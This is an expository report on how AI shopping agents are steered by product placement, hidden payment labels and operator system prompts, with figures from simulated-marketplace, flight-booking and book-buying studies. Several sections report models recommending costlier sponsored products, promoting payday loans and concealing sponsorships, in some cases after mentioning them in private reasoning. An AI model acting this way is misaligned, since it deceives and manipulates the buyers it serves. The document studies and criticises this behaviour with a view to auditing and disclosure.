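| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.9% | 24.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.0% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.9% | 42.6% |

The agents were less likely to choose products tagged as sponsored and much more likely to choose products the platform endorsed. The researchers calculated how much a seller with the endorsement badge could raise its price without losing sales: 92% for Claude Sonnet 4, 65% for GPT-4.1 and 138% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

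Position also mattered, but its effect differed by model. For a product that Claude Sonnet 4 chose 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner, moving it to the second or third column of the top row raised the rate about fivefold. Moving it to the top left corner raised the rate only half as much. In a plain text list, the kind an agent might get through a tool, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favored the first position and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third. A later poster on the work, which lists Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, gives no figures but also reports that position affects models differently, that a sponsored tag lowers selection and that a platform's endorsement raises it.

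These results give shops an incentive to promote products with badges instead of open sponsored labels. A badge increases a product's sales a lot, while a sponsored tag reduces them somewhat if the product's position stays the same, although sellers usually pay to move up. If a shop awarded badges partly for the margin it earned, an agent would still read them as marks of quality. ACES did not test how shops award badges, so this is only a possibility.

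Newer models may depend less on order. In Search Engine Journal's six product searches, Haiku 4.5 picked the catalog's top-ranked product 8% of the time, Sonnet 5 never did, and Opus 5 did 20% of the time. Random picks from 20 products would choose it 5% of the time. But order still mattered in some searches. The reporter ran eight skincare searches with the list in its original order and then reversed, so that the top product came last. In 80 picks per order, Haiku chose that product 28 times when it was first and 11 times when it was last, while Sonnet went from 15 to 11. In a search for mineral sunscreen, all three models almost stopped picking the product once it was last, and none of their stated reasons mentioned position. Each model made only ten picks per version of a search, so the results for single searches are rough.

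### Marketplaces that steer the agent

Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine simulated marketplaces for *CAVEAT*, covering goods and services such as lodging, groceries and sneakers. The agent searches, compares and buys by itself, rather than only choosing from a ranked list. Each task has exactly one best product, which meets all the buyer's requirements and beats or matches every other qualifying product on each stated preference, such as lowest price or lightest weight. The researchers could therefore score each purchase without deciding how a buyer would trade one preference against another.

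Each task has two versions with the same request, products and prices. One has no steering, and the other combines eight common selling techniques, including sponsored placement, preferential ranking, scarcity cues, preselected add-ons and drip pricing, where some of the cost appears only late in the purchase. The techniques promote a randomly chosen set of products that never includes the best one. They change only the order, prominence and timing of the information, which is all true and available to the agent before it buys.

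Across five model families and 52 tasks, agents bought the best product 78.6% of the time without steering and 17.3% with it. The strongest model in that comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol at low reasoning effort, fell from 91.0% to 53.8%.

The researchers also tested each steering technique separately on GPT-5.6 Sol, using 20 general retail tasks. Without steering, the model bought the best product every time. The two techniques that change where products appear lowered that rate the most, with sponsored placement cutting it to 63.3% and preferential ranking to 75.0%. Drip pricing cut it to 83.3%, and each of the other five techniques lowered it by 10 percentage points or less. With all eight together, the rate was 51.7%.

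In another experiment, Li and colleagues moved one inferior product from its normal place to a sponsored slot near the top and changed nothing else. Before the move, agents opened its page in 45 of 60 runs but never bought it. Afterward, they opened it in all 60 runs and bought it in 48, so most of the change came from how they treated the product after opening its page. This is consistent with the penalty for sponsored tags in ACES, which held position fixed. Here the position changed too, and the better spot more than made up for any such penalty.

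Li and colleagues then expanded the catalog to 2,112 products on 88 pages of results. GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort bought the best product in 90% of runs without steering and in none of the 50 runs with it. All 50 steered runs stopped on the first page, although the agent could have kept going, so it chose only from the products the ranker had put there. On the smaller catalogs of about 70 products, the same model at the same effort withstood steering in 90% of runs. Extra reasoning therefore did little for an agent that stopped before it reached the best product.

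Changing the software around the model raised the rate of best purchases on the large catalog from 0% to 80%. The researchers had the agent write down the buyer's requirements before browsing, and gave it a tool for checking, before it paid, whether it had searched widely enough and settled the facts that mattered. Similar advice in the system prompt, without the written requirements or the tool, raised the rate to only 13.3%. With the checking tool alone, the rate was 66.7%.

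This remedy works because the best product is still in the catalog. If the operator has saved a filter that limits results to three shops, an agent could check its search just as carefully and still buy headphones D.

The agents also fell short of the headphone model's perfect judgment. In the large catalog, the researchers gave the agent two preferences that the buyer had not ranked, and varied only which one came first in the request. Of the products it had inspected, the agent bought the one that was best on the first-listed preference in 45 of 50 runs with one order and 41 of 50 with the other. In another test with drip pricing as the only steering, GPT-5.6 Terra, a smaller model, bought the drip-priced product in 35 of 60 runs because the full price appeared only on the product's page.

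Li and colleagues describe the version with all eight techniques as a stress test, not an estimate of how often agents fail on real sites. Real requests are often vaguer and may have no single best answer. Most of the detailed experiments also use one simulated shop and a few dozen runs each.

### The Alexa for Shopping study

Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon's AI Doesn't Read the Rankings* describes a study that seems to point the other way. In May and June, Autopilotbrand.com, a vendor that helps sellers optimize for AI, asked Amazon's AI assistant, Alexa for Shopping, 1,963 questions. It also ran a plain search for each question, such as "queen mattress" for "what is the best queen mattress?", and compared the results.

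Of the assistant's 12,810 recommendations, 63.9% were outside the top ten unpaid search results, and 40.9% were nowhere on the visible results page. Only 14.3% were products with a sponsored listing on that page, and 83% of those also ranked there without payment. Sponsored products with no unpaid ranking there therefore made up about 2.4% of all recommendations.

These numbers are good evidence that the assistant did not simply repeat the search page and that ads on that page did not get products into its answers. Marketplace Pulse takes them as a sign that rank and advertising do not yet shape what the assistant recommends.

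That is true of the search page's ranking, but the assistant may have its own. Amazon's catalog is far too large for a language model to read for every question, so some program almost certainly picks out candidates first. Outsiders can't see how that program scores products or what goes into the scores. The scores might depend only on things like detailed listings and good reviews, or they might also favor Amazon's own brands, which Qiu and Mei call platform self-preferencing. The study compared the assistant's final recommendations with the search page, and either kind of score could produce the same gap between them.

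Search Engine Journal's test shows how a measure like this can mislead. In the six product searches, Sonnet 5 chose only from the 20 products the catalog returned, so it depended completely on the catalog for its options. But it never chose the top-ranked product, which might look like independence from the ranking.

The queries in the comparison were also worded differently. Even with the same ranker, a question about the best queen mattress may bring up different products from a search for "queen mattress", so some of the 63.9% may come from the extra words.

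The study's sponsor seems to expect the assistant to have its own selection rules. Its chief executive, Christian Umbach, calls the assistant's recommendations a "third shelf" alongside unpaid search results and ads, and says brands need richer catalog data to get onto it. His company stands to benefit from that advice, but the advice makes sense only if the assistant selects products by some rule that sellers can learn to satisfy.

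A second ranking is therefore the more likely explanation, but it is unclear whether payment affects it. The study is a snapshot from one US account, and its 14.3% figure covers products advertised on the search page, not those advertised inside the assistant, where Amazon also sells ads.

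## How payment labels are lost on the way to the model

When a product's payment label reaches the model, an honest model can tell the buyer about the payment. Many labels don't get that far.

Suppose the maker of headphones E pays an 8% commission on each sale. The catalog provider knows about the commission, because it collects the money, and it can mention it in the search result or leave it out. On its way to the buyer, the label can disappear at four points:

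| Where the label disappears | What happens | Did the model have the label? |
|---|---|---|
| Catalog | The search result never contains it | No |
| Operator's code | The code drops it before the model reads the result | No |
| Model | The rationale leaves it out | Yes |
| App | The app prints no label, or cuts the part of the answer that mentions one | Yes |

If the catalog or the operator's code drops the payment label, the model is sincere but has no information about the payment. The model can also receive the label and leave it out, either deliberately or because it didn't notice it. The buyer sees the same unlabeled recommendation in every case.

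The app doesn't have to rely on the model, though. The operator's software has the search result before the model does, so it can print "promoted" beside the picture whatever the model writes. That gives the label two routes to the buyer:

chance the buyer sees it = sent × [1 − (1 − kept × mentioned) × (1 − displayed)]

The buyer's chance of seeing a payment label depends on how likely the catalog is to send it, the operator's code is to keep it in the model's context, the model is to mention it after reading it, and the app is to display it directly. Suppose the catalog always sends the label, the code keeps it 90% of the time and the app never displays it. If models mentioned labels about as often as Young's models mentioned hints in their final answers, a third of the time, the buyer would see the label in 30% of purchases. An app that always displayed the label would raise this to 100%,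 even if the model never read it. If the catalog never sent the label, the chance would be zero.

The formula treats the steps as independent, but one company, the operator, controls both "kept" and "displayed", so an operator that drops the label on one route may well drop it on the other.

### What Shopify sends with a promoted product

Shopify's promoted placements show how a payment label starts out. In autumn 2026 the program was an invitation-only developer preview for operators, and Shopify warned that its details might change.

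An operator in the program turns on a setting called "Earn commission" for a saved catalog, though the setting is on by default for catalogs the operator creates after joining. The agent includes the catalog's identifier in its searches, and the settings on Shopify's server determine whether Shopify blends promoted products into the ranked results. Each promoted product comes back with a placement object, a small block of data that contains a type, which is always "affiliate", and a commission percentage. Unpaid results have no placement object.

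Shopify pays the operator 0.3% of the value of purchases it credits to that operator. Merchants can add to this through Shopify's advertising program, Shop Campaigns, in which they set a budget and the cost they will accept per customer. In the documentation's example, the operator earns 1.5% in total on a promoted trail shoe, so the merchant funds 1.2 percentage points. At those rates, the operator would earn $3.00 on a $200 pair of headphones with the promotion and 60 cents without it.

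The promoted shoe is first in that example and an unpaid shoe second, but the products are fictional, so the order proves nothing. Shopify does not state in its documentation whether a higher commission raises a product's rank. Search Engine Journal (2026) also found no answer as of October 27. Outsiders can't test it because Shopify sends them only unpaid results, and the documentation names no developer that has joined.

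Shopify tells merchants that the agent controls the final ranking. This is true of the model's pick from the results it receives, but it doesn't explain how Shopify ordered those results. A "6%" label on headphones D would look the same whether the commission weight was 0 or 3, so reporting the label would not show whether the commission put D on the list.

The label can also overstate or understate the operator's commission. The operator earns more than 0.3% only if the buyer completes the purchase in Shop, Shopify's own app and website. If the agent checks out through Shopify's cart or checkout tools, the operator earns 0.3%, although the placement object may still show 1.5%. Every product link in a participating operator's search results carries tracking codes, whether or not the product is promoted, and every eligible item in a credited order earns a commission. Going by the documentation,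 an operator can therefore earn the base rate on a product that has no placement object.

### Lookups that keep the commission and drop the label

Shopify expects an agent to search first and then look up the details of a promising product. Under the draft version of the standard behind these tools, an operator can send its catalog identifier with lookups too. Shopify then adds the tracking codes that let it credit the operator for a resulting purchase, but leaves out the placement object. Developers who want to see commission rates have to use search.

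A product lookup that omits the payment label does little harm if the earlier labeled search result is still in the model's context, because the model can connect the two. But a buyer may paste a product link into the chat, or ask the agent to reorder something from a list saved last week. The model then reads only the lookup and has no label to report, even though the operator may earn a commission on the sale.

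The response to the same lookup may contain a field named "disclosures", which holds safety information such as choking hazards. Shopify notes that this is separate from the disclosures an operator must make about paid placements. A model that searches the response for information it should disclose could find the safety information and miss the commission.

In an earlier edition of the documentation, Shopify had the agent ask for paid results in the search call itself, with the word "affiliate" among its inputs. Only promoted links included a code identifying the developer. A model that wrote its own calls could have known it was requesting paid products. Now the request contains an identifier that means nothing to the model, and the tracking codes appear on paid and unpaid links alike. The newer version is better in one respect, because every promoted search result shows its full commission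 rate, while the older version showed a rate only when a merchant paid extra.

Other catalogs may send a label only on request. Channel3, whose product catalog lets agents search across stores, includes commission data only if the developer asks for it and has an account key. The key also provides links that can earn money, according to Channel3's reference for its search tool. An operator could apparently use those links without ever asking for the commission data. Its model would then read unlabeled results even though no one had removed a label.

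### How an operator's code could remove a label

The design allows the operator's code to remove the payment label, though this is not a reported practice. A developer could do so without bad intent. Search results arrive as long structured records, and models cost more to run on longer text, so developers have good reason to pass on only a few fields. In Search Engine Journal's test of three Claude models, the reporter passed on only a few fields for each product. If any of the products had been promoted, that selection would have dropped the placement object.

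Storing results could also remove the payment label. Shopify lets operators keep product descriptions for up to 24 hours but forbids them to store commission values. The quickest way to follow this rule is to delete the whole placement object before saving the record, which also deletes the label.

Shopify tells operators to label promoted products and to mention the commission before the buyer acts on the result, but leaves the wording to them. This instruction covers what the buyer sees, so an operator could comply by showing a label in its app while its model receives no information about payment. The buyer would be better off than with no label, but if the model were asked "is anyone paying for this?", its answer would still be uninformed.

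### The November 2026 census of MCP servers

Shopify is one catalog with a documented label. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) looks more broadly at what agents receive by searching public MCP servers for advertising.

The researchers collected server addresses from public sources such as directory listings, software packages, security certificate logs, configuration files on GitHub and the documentation of 173 advertising networks for agents. On November 12, 2026, they contacted 332,130 addresses, of which 101,363 answered without a login and listed what they offered. They then called read-only tools with queries a language model had written for each tool, and got usable results from 79,892 servers.

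An item counted as an ad only if there was evidence that someone paid for it, such as a "sponsored" mark, a statement by the server's owner or an affiliate link, which has a code that earns its holder a commission. Keyword searches flagged candidate servers, and language models working separately then checked them using the same definitions. Nobody opened the ad links, because a click might have billed an advertiser.

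Of the 101,363 open endpoints, 579 (0.57%) showed evidence of ads. Most of this evidence was in the servers' descriptions of themselves and their tools. Only 226 servers returned ads in response to the queries. Among 122,656 software packages that developers can install and run themselves, 52 served ads.

The researchers examined 6,499 ads from the 226 servers for five kinds of disclosure drawn from US and EU guidance:

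| What the ad contained | Share of ads |
|---|---|
| The advertiser's name | 30.0% |
| A statement of the commercial relationship | 28.7% |
| An explicit sponsored label | 9.3% |
| Separation from unpaid results | 6.5% |
| The reason for selecting this ad | 5.5% |
| None of the five | 42.2% |

So for these ads, the "sent" term in the formula is about 0.09 if only an explicit label counts, and 0.58 if any of the five counts. Even a fully honest model could not have passed on an explicit label for the other 91%.

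Ads in structured fields contained three of the five elements on average, compared with 1.17 for ads marked in running text. Part of this gap comes from the definition, since a structured field automatically labels the ad and sets it apart. Shopify's placement object would probably also score about three. It marks the product as a placement, gives the commission and keeps both in a separate field, but omits who is paying and why the product appeared.

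In 64.9% of cases, the link also hid its destination, usually behind a redirect on the server's own domain, such as "operator.com/go/abc123". A model cannot tell which store it is sending the buyer to unless it opens the link.

In a further experiment on 171 tools, repeating a query returned nearly the same ads, while changing the topic or adding an intention to buy changed them substantially. Each tool's level of disclosure stayed the same across queries. A buyer who rephrases a request is therefore unlikely to get a label that was missing the first time, and an auditor probably needs only a few queries to check how a tool labels its ads.

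### What the census leaves out

The 0.57% is a lower bound on the share of servers that carry ads. It covers only servers that left a public trace, and it misses any ads on the 159,724 endpoints in the researchers' list that required credentials. The team also used a fixed set of queries, on a few dates, from one location. The search would not have found Shopify's promoted placements, because Shopify sends them only to operators in its program.

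The count of paid items also leaves out those with no trace of payment. If a seller pays a server's owner a flat fee for the top spot and the link is an ordinary one, the researchers' definition treats the product as unpaid. None of these items has a label, so the true labeled share among paid items on the open servers is probably below 9.3%.

However, many of the ads the census found may not have steered anyone. Pouryousef and colleagues attribute most of the ads that server owners inserted to affiliate links, and an owner can add an affiliate code to a product the server would have listed anyway. They found only 197 ads, on 9 servers, in which the owner had inserted a sponsored item, which can change what the agent receives and in what order. The census also counts servers rather than searches, so a hobbyist's server weighs as much as one that handles millions of purchases. It is better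 evidence about how servers label payment than about how much payment changes what people buy.

The measurement also covers only the catalog's part of the path, up to the server's response. The researchers did not observe what an operator's code kept, what a model mentioned or what an app displayed, and there is no comparable figure for those steps yet. They suggest replaying the saved responses through real apps to see how often the label reaches the answer.

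### Who gains when the label is missing

Models tend to choose a product less often when it has a sponsored tag and is otherwise unchanged, so both the seller and the operator have a reason to prefer no tag.

Suppose 1,000 buyers ask for headphones, every pair costs $200, and one promoted pair pays the operator 1.5%. Without a label, the model picks that pair 10% of the time, which makes 100 sales and earns the operator $300. With a label, the rate falls to 8%, as it did for GPT-4.1 in the ACES simulator, and the operator's income from that pair falls to $240. The 20 buyers who choose another pair may still earn the operator the 0.3% base rate, or $12. In that case, the label costs the operator $48, or 16% of its original income from the promoted pair, and the seller loses 20 sales.

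This assumes that buyers complete the purchase in Shop and that models react to Shopify's placement object as they did to a tag on a mock shopping page. Search Engine Journal has tested how models treat inflated review counts but not commission figures. A model might not interpret "affiliate" and "1.5" as a payment to the company that built it.

If the penalty carries over, developers who train models to be warier of ads increase the incentive to hide them. A catalog that labels its paid products honestly would also sell fewer of them through agents than a competitor that doesn't, and sellers would notice. This doesn't prove that the missing labels in the census were deliberate. Neglect could explain most of them, especially where a server's owner added an affiliate code to its links without considering what a model would read.

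### A label on each item, and an owner who lies

Pouryousef and colleagues propose adding a standard annotation to each ad in an MCP result. It would contain a sponsored flag, the advertiser, the reason for selecting the ad, the commercial relationship and the link's true destination. The buyer's app would display these fields next to the product regardless of what the model wrote. The researchers want the annotation in the protocol because server owners insert most of the ads whose source is known. A standard that only advertising networks adopted would therefore miss most servers.

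The annotation raises both "sent" and "displayed" in the formula, and what the model mentions no longer matters. It would also fix accidental losses, such as a lookup that omits the placement object, if the server attached the annotation to every response.

A dishonest server owner is a harder case. The researchers suggest that apps and directories compare each declaration with the links in the same result. How well this works depends on the lie:

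| False declaration | Evidence in the result | Would the comparison catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| No sponsored flag, but the link has an affiliate code | The code | Yes |
| No sponsored flag, and the link redirects through the owner's domain | A redirect of unknown purpose | It raises suspicion |
| A false destination | The link itself, once opened | Yes, if someone opens it |
| No sponsored flag on a product that paid a flat fee | None | No |
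| A sponsored flag on a rival that paid nothing | None | No |

The first check is easy to run and would cover many current ad links, since 41.7% of those in the census had an affiliate code. But dishonest owners could learn to avoid it by selling hidden placements for monthly fees, which leave no mark on a link, instead of commissions. False labels are a new risk. If models avoid sponsored items, a server's owner could steer them away from a competitor's headphones by falsely marking them as ads.

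The app could reduce both temptations by showing the payment label to the buyer and withholding it from the model. A label the model never read could not make it less likely to pick the product. But the model would then be unable to give paid products less weight, and the buyer would have to do that with only one recommendation on the screen. The proposal leaves this choice to whoever builds the app.

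A server's owner may also make a false declaration in good faith. Some servers pass on listings from other services, and the census could not identify who had inserted 41.7% of the ads it traced. Like the model, an owner that relays a product may not know about a payment further upstream, and would then declare the product unpaid.

The annotation also reaches shoppers only if the app's owner is willing to show it. The maker of an independent assistant may be glad to expose ads in another company's catalog, because the two companies have different interests. A retailer that runs both the catalog and the assistant would have to disclose its own ads, and an operator that shares in the commission would have to disclose payments it benefits from.

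## Operator instructions that favor a seller

The operator's system prompt always reaches the model, even if a payment label never does. An operator can use that prompt to favor a seller without changing the catalog, the filter or the ranker. How much the buyer can then learn from the model depends on the wording of the instruction and which program receives it.

### Open, disguised and displaced instructions

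In this version of the six-headphone example, the ranker ignores commissions and passes all six pairs to the model. Without operator instructions, the model picks A, which has a fit of 90. But the operator has a deal with the makers of D, E and F and would rather sell one of those.

An open instruction names the product or brand to prefer, such as "Recommend headphones E whenever they meet the customer's request." The model picks E, and the buyer loses 14 points of fit. The model might explain that E is comfortable, lasts a long flight and costs less than $200. All of that may be true, but the rationale isn't sincere because it omits the instruction that the model read and that decided the choice. To be sincere, the model would also have to say that the company behind the assistant prefers E.

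A disguised instruction gives a neutral-sounding criterion that only partners meet, such as "Recommend only headphones with the SureFlight comfort seal." The catalog shows that D, E and F have the seal, but not that the operator sells the seal, and only to its partners. The model excludes A, B and C and picks D, explaining that D is the best fit among the pairs with the seal. This rationale is sincere and faithful because it includes the criterion the model used, and the model had no information about how a seller gets the seal.

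Reading the system prompt would not always expose a disguised instruction. An operator might limit its agent to headphones with a two-year warranty to protect buyers, or because all its partners offer one, and the instruction would be the same. A close match between the criterion and the list of partners is a better clue. There are 20 ways to choose three pairs out of six, so a criterion that selected three pairs for reasons unrelated to the partnerships would select D, E and F about one time in 20. Matches in both this category and another of the same size would occur by coincidence about one time in 400. An auditor with the partner list could work this out, but the model does not have the list.

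A displaced instruction goes to a different component from the one that answers the buyer. Suppose a small model turns the buyer's request into a search query, and a larger model reads the results and replies. The operator tells the small model, "Add 'SureFlight' to every headphone search." The search returns D, E and F, and the larger model picks D and truthfully calls it the best of the three. Its rationale is also sincere and faithful. If the operator's code includes the finished query in the larger model's context, that model could mention the unexpected word, but it would still have no information about why the word was there.

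An operator could also move the instruction to a component that questions the buyer before the search. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines this route in a synthetic stress test, without human shoppers. An agent that asks "Would you like a certified comfort seal?" but never asks about battery life gets an answer that suits the partners. The buyer's "yes" then enters the context as the buyer's own preference, which the answering model can cite in good faith.

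| Instruction | Purchase | Fit lost | What the model can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | E | 14 | The operator's preference for E |
| Disguised | D | 10 | The seal, but not who can get one |
| Displaced | D | 10 | At most, traces in the query or results |

### A sponsored flight at twice the price

The main experiments so far have used explicit instructions. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models from seven families as the assistant on a flight booking website. The system prompt listed three sponsoring airlines and included an instruction to favor them. One version of the instruction was "Try to guide customers towards purchasing flights from our sponsoring partners." A customer then asked for a flight from New York to Mumbai that day. The model received two options with similar schedules, a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 and another for $500 to $699.

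Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. (*Study Finds That AI Shopping Agents Are Manipulating Consumers*, a press account by Landes, gives the number as 15.) Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials. The prompt also mentioned the customer's job. When the job suggested a low income, as with a warehouse worker, only eight models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 with extended thinking was the only model that never recommended it to customers with high-status jobs. Two rewordings of the system prompt made no significant difference.

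Wu and colleagues next told the models what commission the website would earn and how much money the customer had. They described each model's behavior with a logistic formula:

P(sponsored) = σ(α + β × (*c*ₙ − *c*ₛ)/*w* + γ × *r* × *c*ₛ)

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The prices of the unsponsored and sponsored flights are *c*ₙ and *c*ₛ, the customer's wealth is *w* and the commission rate is *r*. α measures how readily the model recommends the sponsor regardless of these values, β how much the model weighs the customer's loss, and γ how much it weighs the website's gain. The researchers rescaled the loss and gain terms so that β and γ would be comparable.

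With flights at $600 and $1,300, the fraction that β multiplies is −0.07 for a customer with $10,000 and −0.7 for one with $1,000. A positive β therefore makes the model less likely to recommend the expensive flight to a poorer customer. Gemini 3 Pro had a β of 2.57 and a γ of 0.01, so it responded strongly to the customer's finances and hardly at all to the commission. GPT-5.1 with reasoning had a β of 0.81 and a γ of 0.35. Across the models, β was usually positive, while γ was often near zero and sometimes negative. Wu and colleagues point out that the low γ values may partly reflect a ceiling effect, because a model that nearly always recommends the sponsor has little room to respond to a higher commission rate.

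Models respond only weakly to commissions, and a bare request to favor some airlines already produces most of the steering, so an operator doesn't need to tell the model about its commissions. A model given only that request can disclose the preference but not the money behind it.

Even when the customer could afford only the cheaper ticket, the models recommended the expensive one 21.4% of the time on average.

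In another experiment, the customer asked to book the unsponsored flight by name. Most models brought up the sponsored one anyway, and GPT-5.1 did so in up to 94% of replies. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the replies and found no false claims about price, duration or stopovers. But on average, models that mentioned the sponsored flight failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never described the sponsored flight more favorably than the one the customer wanted, yet it left out the sponsorship in 95% to 100% of the replies that mentioned the flight. None of the system prompts included an instruction to hide the sponsorship. These replies described the flights accurately but didn't disclose why the sponsored one came up, so they fall among the withheld or unnoticed cases.

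The travel blog View from the Wing, in *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, objects that the models merely followed instructions. It correctly adds that the test is no evidence that ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini is steering anyone, because Wu and colleagues tested what an operator could get a model to do with one sentence and did not look at what operators actually write.

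Obedience doesn't fully explain what models recommend, though. Wu and colleagues asked ten models to promote two payday lenders, which make short, very expensive loans, but only where the model thought it necessary for the user's benefit. Nine of the ten recommended the loans to people in financial trouble more than 60% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.5 did so at most 1% of the time, so a model can evidently weigh a commercial instruction against the harm it would do. Models can also disregard an instruction that protects the customer. When the researchers added a sentence telling the models to act only in the customer's best interests, most recommended the sponsor less, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended it more than 90% of the time. An operator that adds such a sentence in good faith can't assume it works.

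### Naming the platform as the agent's principal

Each of Wu and colleagues' flight prompts gave the model a job on a booking website and asked it to favor sponsors. The job description might tilt the recommendations even without the request. Pouryousef and colleagues cite a paper on this effect, Wadi and Ma's *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?* (2026), whose subtitle calls it "role-induced sponsorship bias". In this role, the agent's principal, the party it acts for, is the booking platform rather than the traveler.

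If the bias holds up in shopping agents, an operator's prompt could favor a seller without openly instructing the model to. For example, "You are the assistant of SkyBook, a travel company" names no airline and sets no criterion. A model with that line in its context could sincerely deny having any instruction to favor a seller even though the line had influenced its choice, so its reason would be sincere but not faithful.

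### What 2,012 book buyers noticed

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how an open instruction affects real people, rather than the simulated customers Wu and colleagues used. In two preregistered experiments (with predictions and methods published in advance), 2,012 US readers of e-books each chose one book from a catalog of 5,495 Kindle titles. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some readers used an ordinary search page, and the rest chatted with one of five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

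| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, model instructed to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Random choice would give 20%. Detection accuracy is the share of the books a reader named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Readers who noticed no bias scored zero. In a further condition, a "Sponsored" label and an advance warning lowered the persuasion rate only to 55.5%, which was not a statistically significant drop.

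The models rarely lied, so a buyer who fact-checked such a conversation would find little wrong with it. Fabrication was only 3 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than of the others. Instead, the models praised the sponsored books, wrote 67 more words about each, and added caveats to the alternatives or described them flatly. The caveats and flat descriptions predicted a sponsored choice better than the praise did, but this is a correlation, because the models decided when to use each technique.

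Hiding the intent lowered the sponsor's persuasion rate by about 20 points, but the rate was still well above those in both placement conditions. Only 14.6% of readers in the hidden-intent group reported any bias.

The five models' results did not differ significantly, which seems at odds with Claude Opus 4.5's restraint in the flight test. One likely reason is that the sponsored flight cost twice as much for roughly the same trip, while a randomly chosen book in the same price range does a reader no obvious harm. The instruction to persuade was also stronger than a request to favor some airlines. If the first reason is right, a model's resistance to operators depends on whether it can detect a loss to the buyer, which in many product categories is small or hard to detect.

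The study is a limited guide to shopping in general. It covers one cheap product in a single session, and a person made the final choice from several visible options. Someone who got a slightly less suitable novel would also have had little reason to feel misled.

### One request for a table

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated Wu and colleagues' experiments on ten models with public weights and on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, with 100 trials per model in each experiment. The effect held up, but its size varied widely between models. Phi-4-mini recommended the sponsored flight 17% of the time and Qwen3.5-9B 81%. GPT-4o did so 45% of the time, less than the original results implied. Maier and colleagues suspect that OpenAI changed the model between the two studies.

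Maier and colleagues then tried ways for the customer to push back. The most effective was a request of about 30 tokens for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation. It cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% across the ten open models and from 53.0% to zero across the two OpenAI models. A table puts a $600 flight next to a $1,300 one, which probably makes the expensive flight hard to recommend. They don't expect the request to help with harmful products. Without the request, the open models promoted payday lenders in 95.8% of trials, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200.

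Maier and colleagues corrected a mistake in their first attempt that matters for measuring sincerity. Their judge initially read each model's private reasoning along with its reply. The reasoning often repeated the system prompt's words about sponsoring partners, so the judge counted the sponsorship as disclosed, and the concealment rate came out at 3%. In the final version, the judge saw only the text meant for the customer, and the open models concealed the sponsorship in 72% of the replies that mentioned the sponsored flight. So in at least some of these cases, the model had written about the sponsorship in its reasoning and then left it out of its answer.

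### What the experiments leave open

In all three sets of experiments, the model that answered the customer had read the instruction. None of the experiments tested a disguised criterion or an instruction given to a separate query writer. Wu and colleagues list search, tool use and memory among the things future tests should add.

A disguised instruction would probably work at least as well as an open one. Claude Opus 4.5 declined to promote payday lenders, presumably because it recognized them. An operator could leave out the names by asking for "lenders with same-day approval and no credit check", but the loans would still be expensive. An instruction to favor headphones with a particular seal would give the model no reason to refuse. This prediction is based on how models behaved in other tests, and an experiment to check it would be cheap to run.

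Salvi and colleagues' placement condition comes closest to a displaced instruction, since the system put sponsored books first and nobody told the model to promote them. The model described sponsored and unsponsored books alike, and the persuasion rate rose only from 22.4% to 26.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. This result does not show that displaced instructions are weak, because readers in that condition could still see and choose other books, whereas a query writer can keep the better headphones from appearing at all.

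The request for a table would also work differently on each form. With the open instruction, the model has all six headphones in its context, and a table would show A beside E. With the seal, the instruction covers recommendations but not tables, so a buyer who asked for a table of every pair the model had seen might see A. With the altered query, the model would produce a fair and accurate table of only D, E and F.

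No one knows how often real operators do any of this. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026), which proposes a method for auditing travel agents, notes that hotels and airlines pay booking sites different commissions, which gives a site a reason to have its assistant favor some of them. In May 2026, Liu judged that no one could yet measure whether a particular deployed assistant did so.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic let operators keep confidential

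Model developers set limits on what operators can ask for. OpenAI's chain of command ranks the company's rules above the operator's instructions, and the operator's instructions above the user's. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) warns that a model trained this way may side with the operator when secret instructions conflict with the user's wishes. It cites an example from OpenAI's Model Spec in which the assistant declines to give information about a competitor's product. So, in principle, telling an assistant to favor the operator's own goods is an ordinary instruction.

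The 2025 Model Spec also allows the assistant to refuse to reveal confidential instructions, but not to misrepresent whether it has any or pretend to follow different ones. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, is similar. Operators may narrow what Claude does, give it a persona and have it decline to share its system prompt, but they may not turn it against the users it serves. Claude should also not lie or create a false impression by framing true statements selectively.

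A model that has read an open instruction to favor a brand should therefore never answer no when a buyer asks "Were you told to favor any brand?", though it may say that it can't discuss its instructions. Both documents are clearer about false denials than about whether a model must bring up a commercial preference when nobody asks. The clause on selective framing comes close to requiring disclosure, because "E suits your request well" creates a false impression if the model would otherwise have recommended A.

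A refusal to answer is only weak evidence of steering. Suppose one operator in five has instructed its agent to favor a seller, and those agents always decline to answer. If the other agents always answered "no", a refusal would prove that there was an instruction. But operators often want their prompts kept private for ordinary reasons. If half of the innocent agents decline as well, the chance that a refusing agent has such an instruction is

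0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3

The refusal raises the buyer's suspicion from 20% to 33%. If every agent declines, it stays at 20%.

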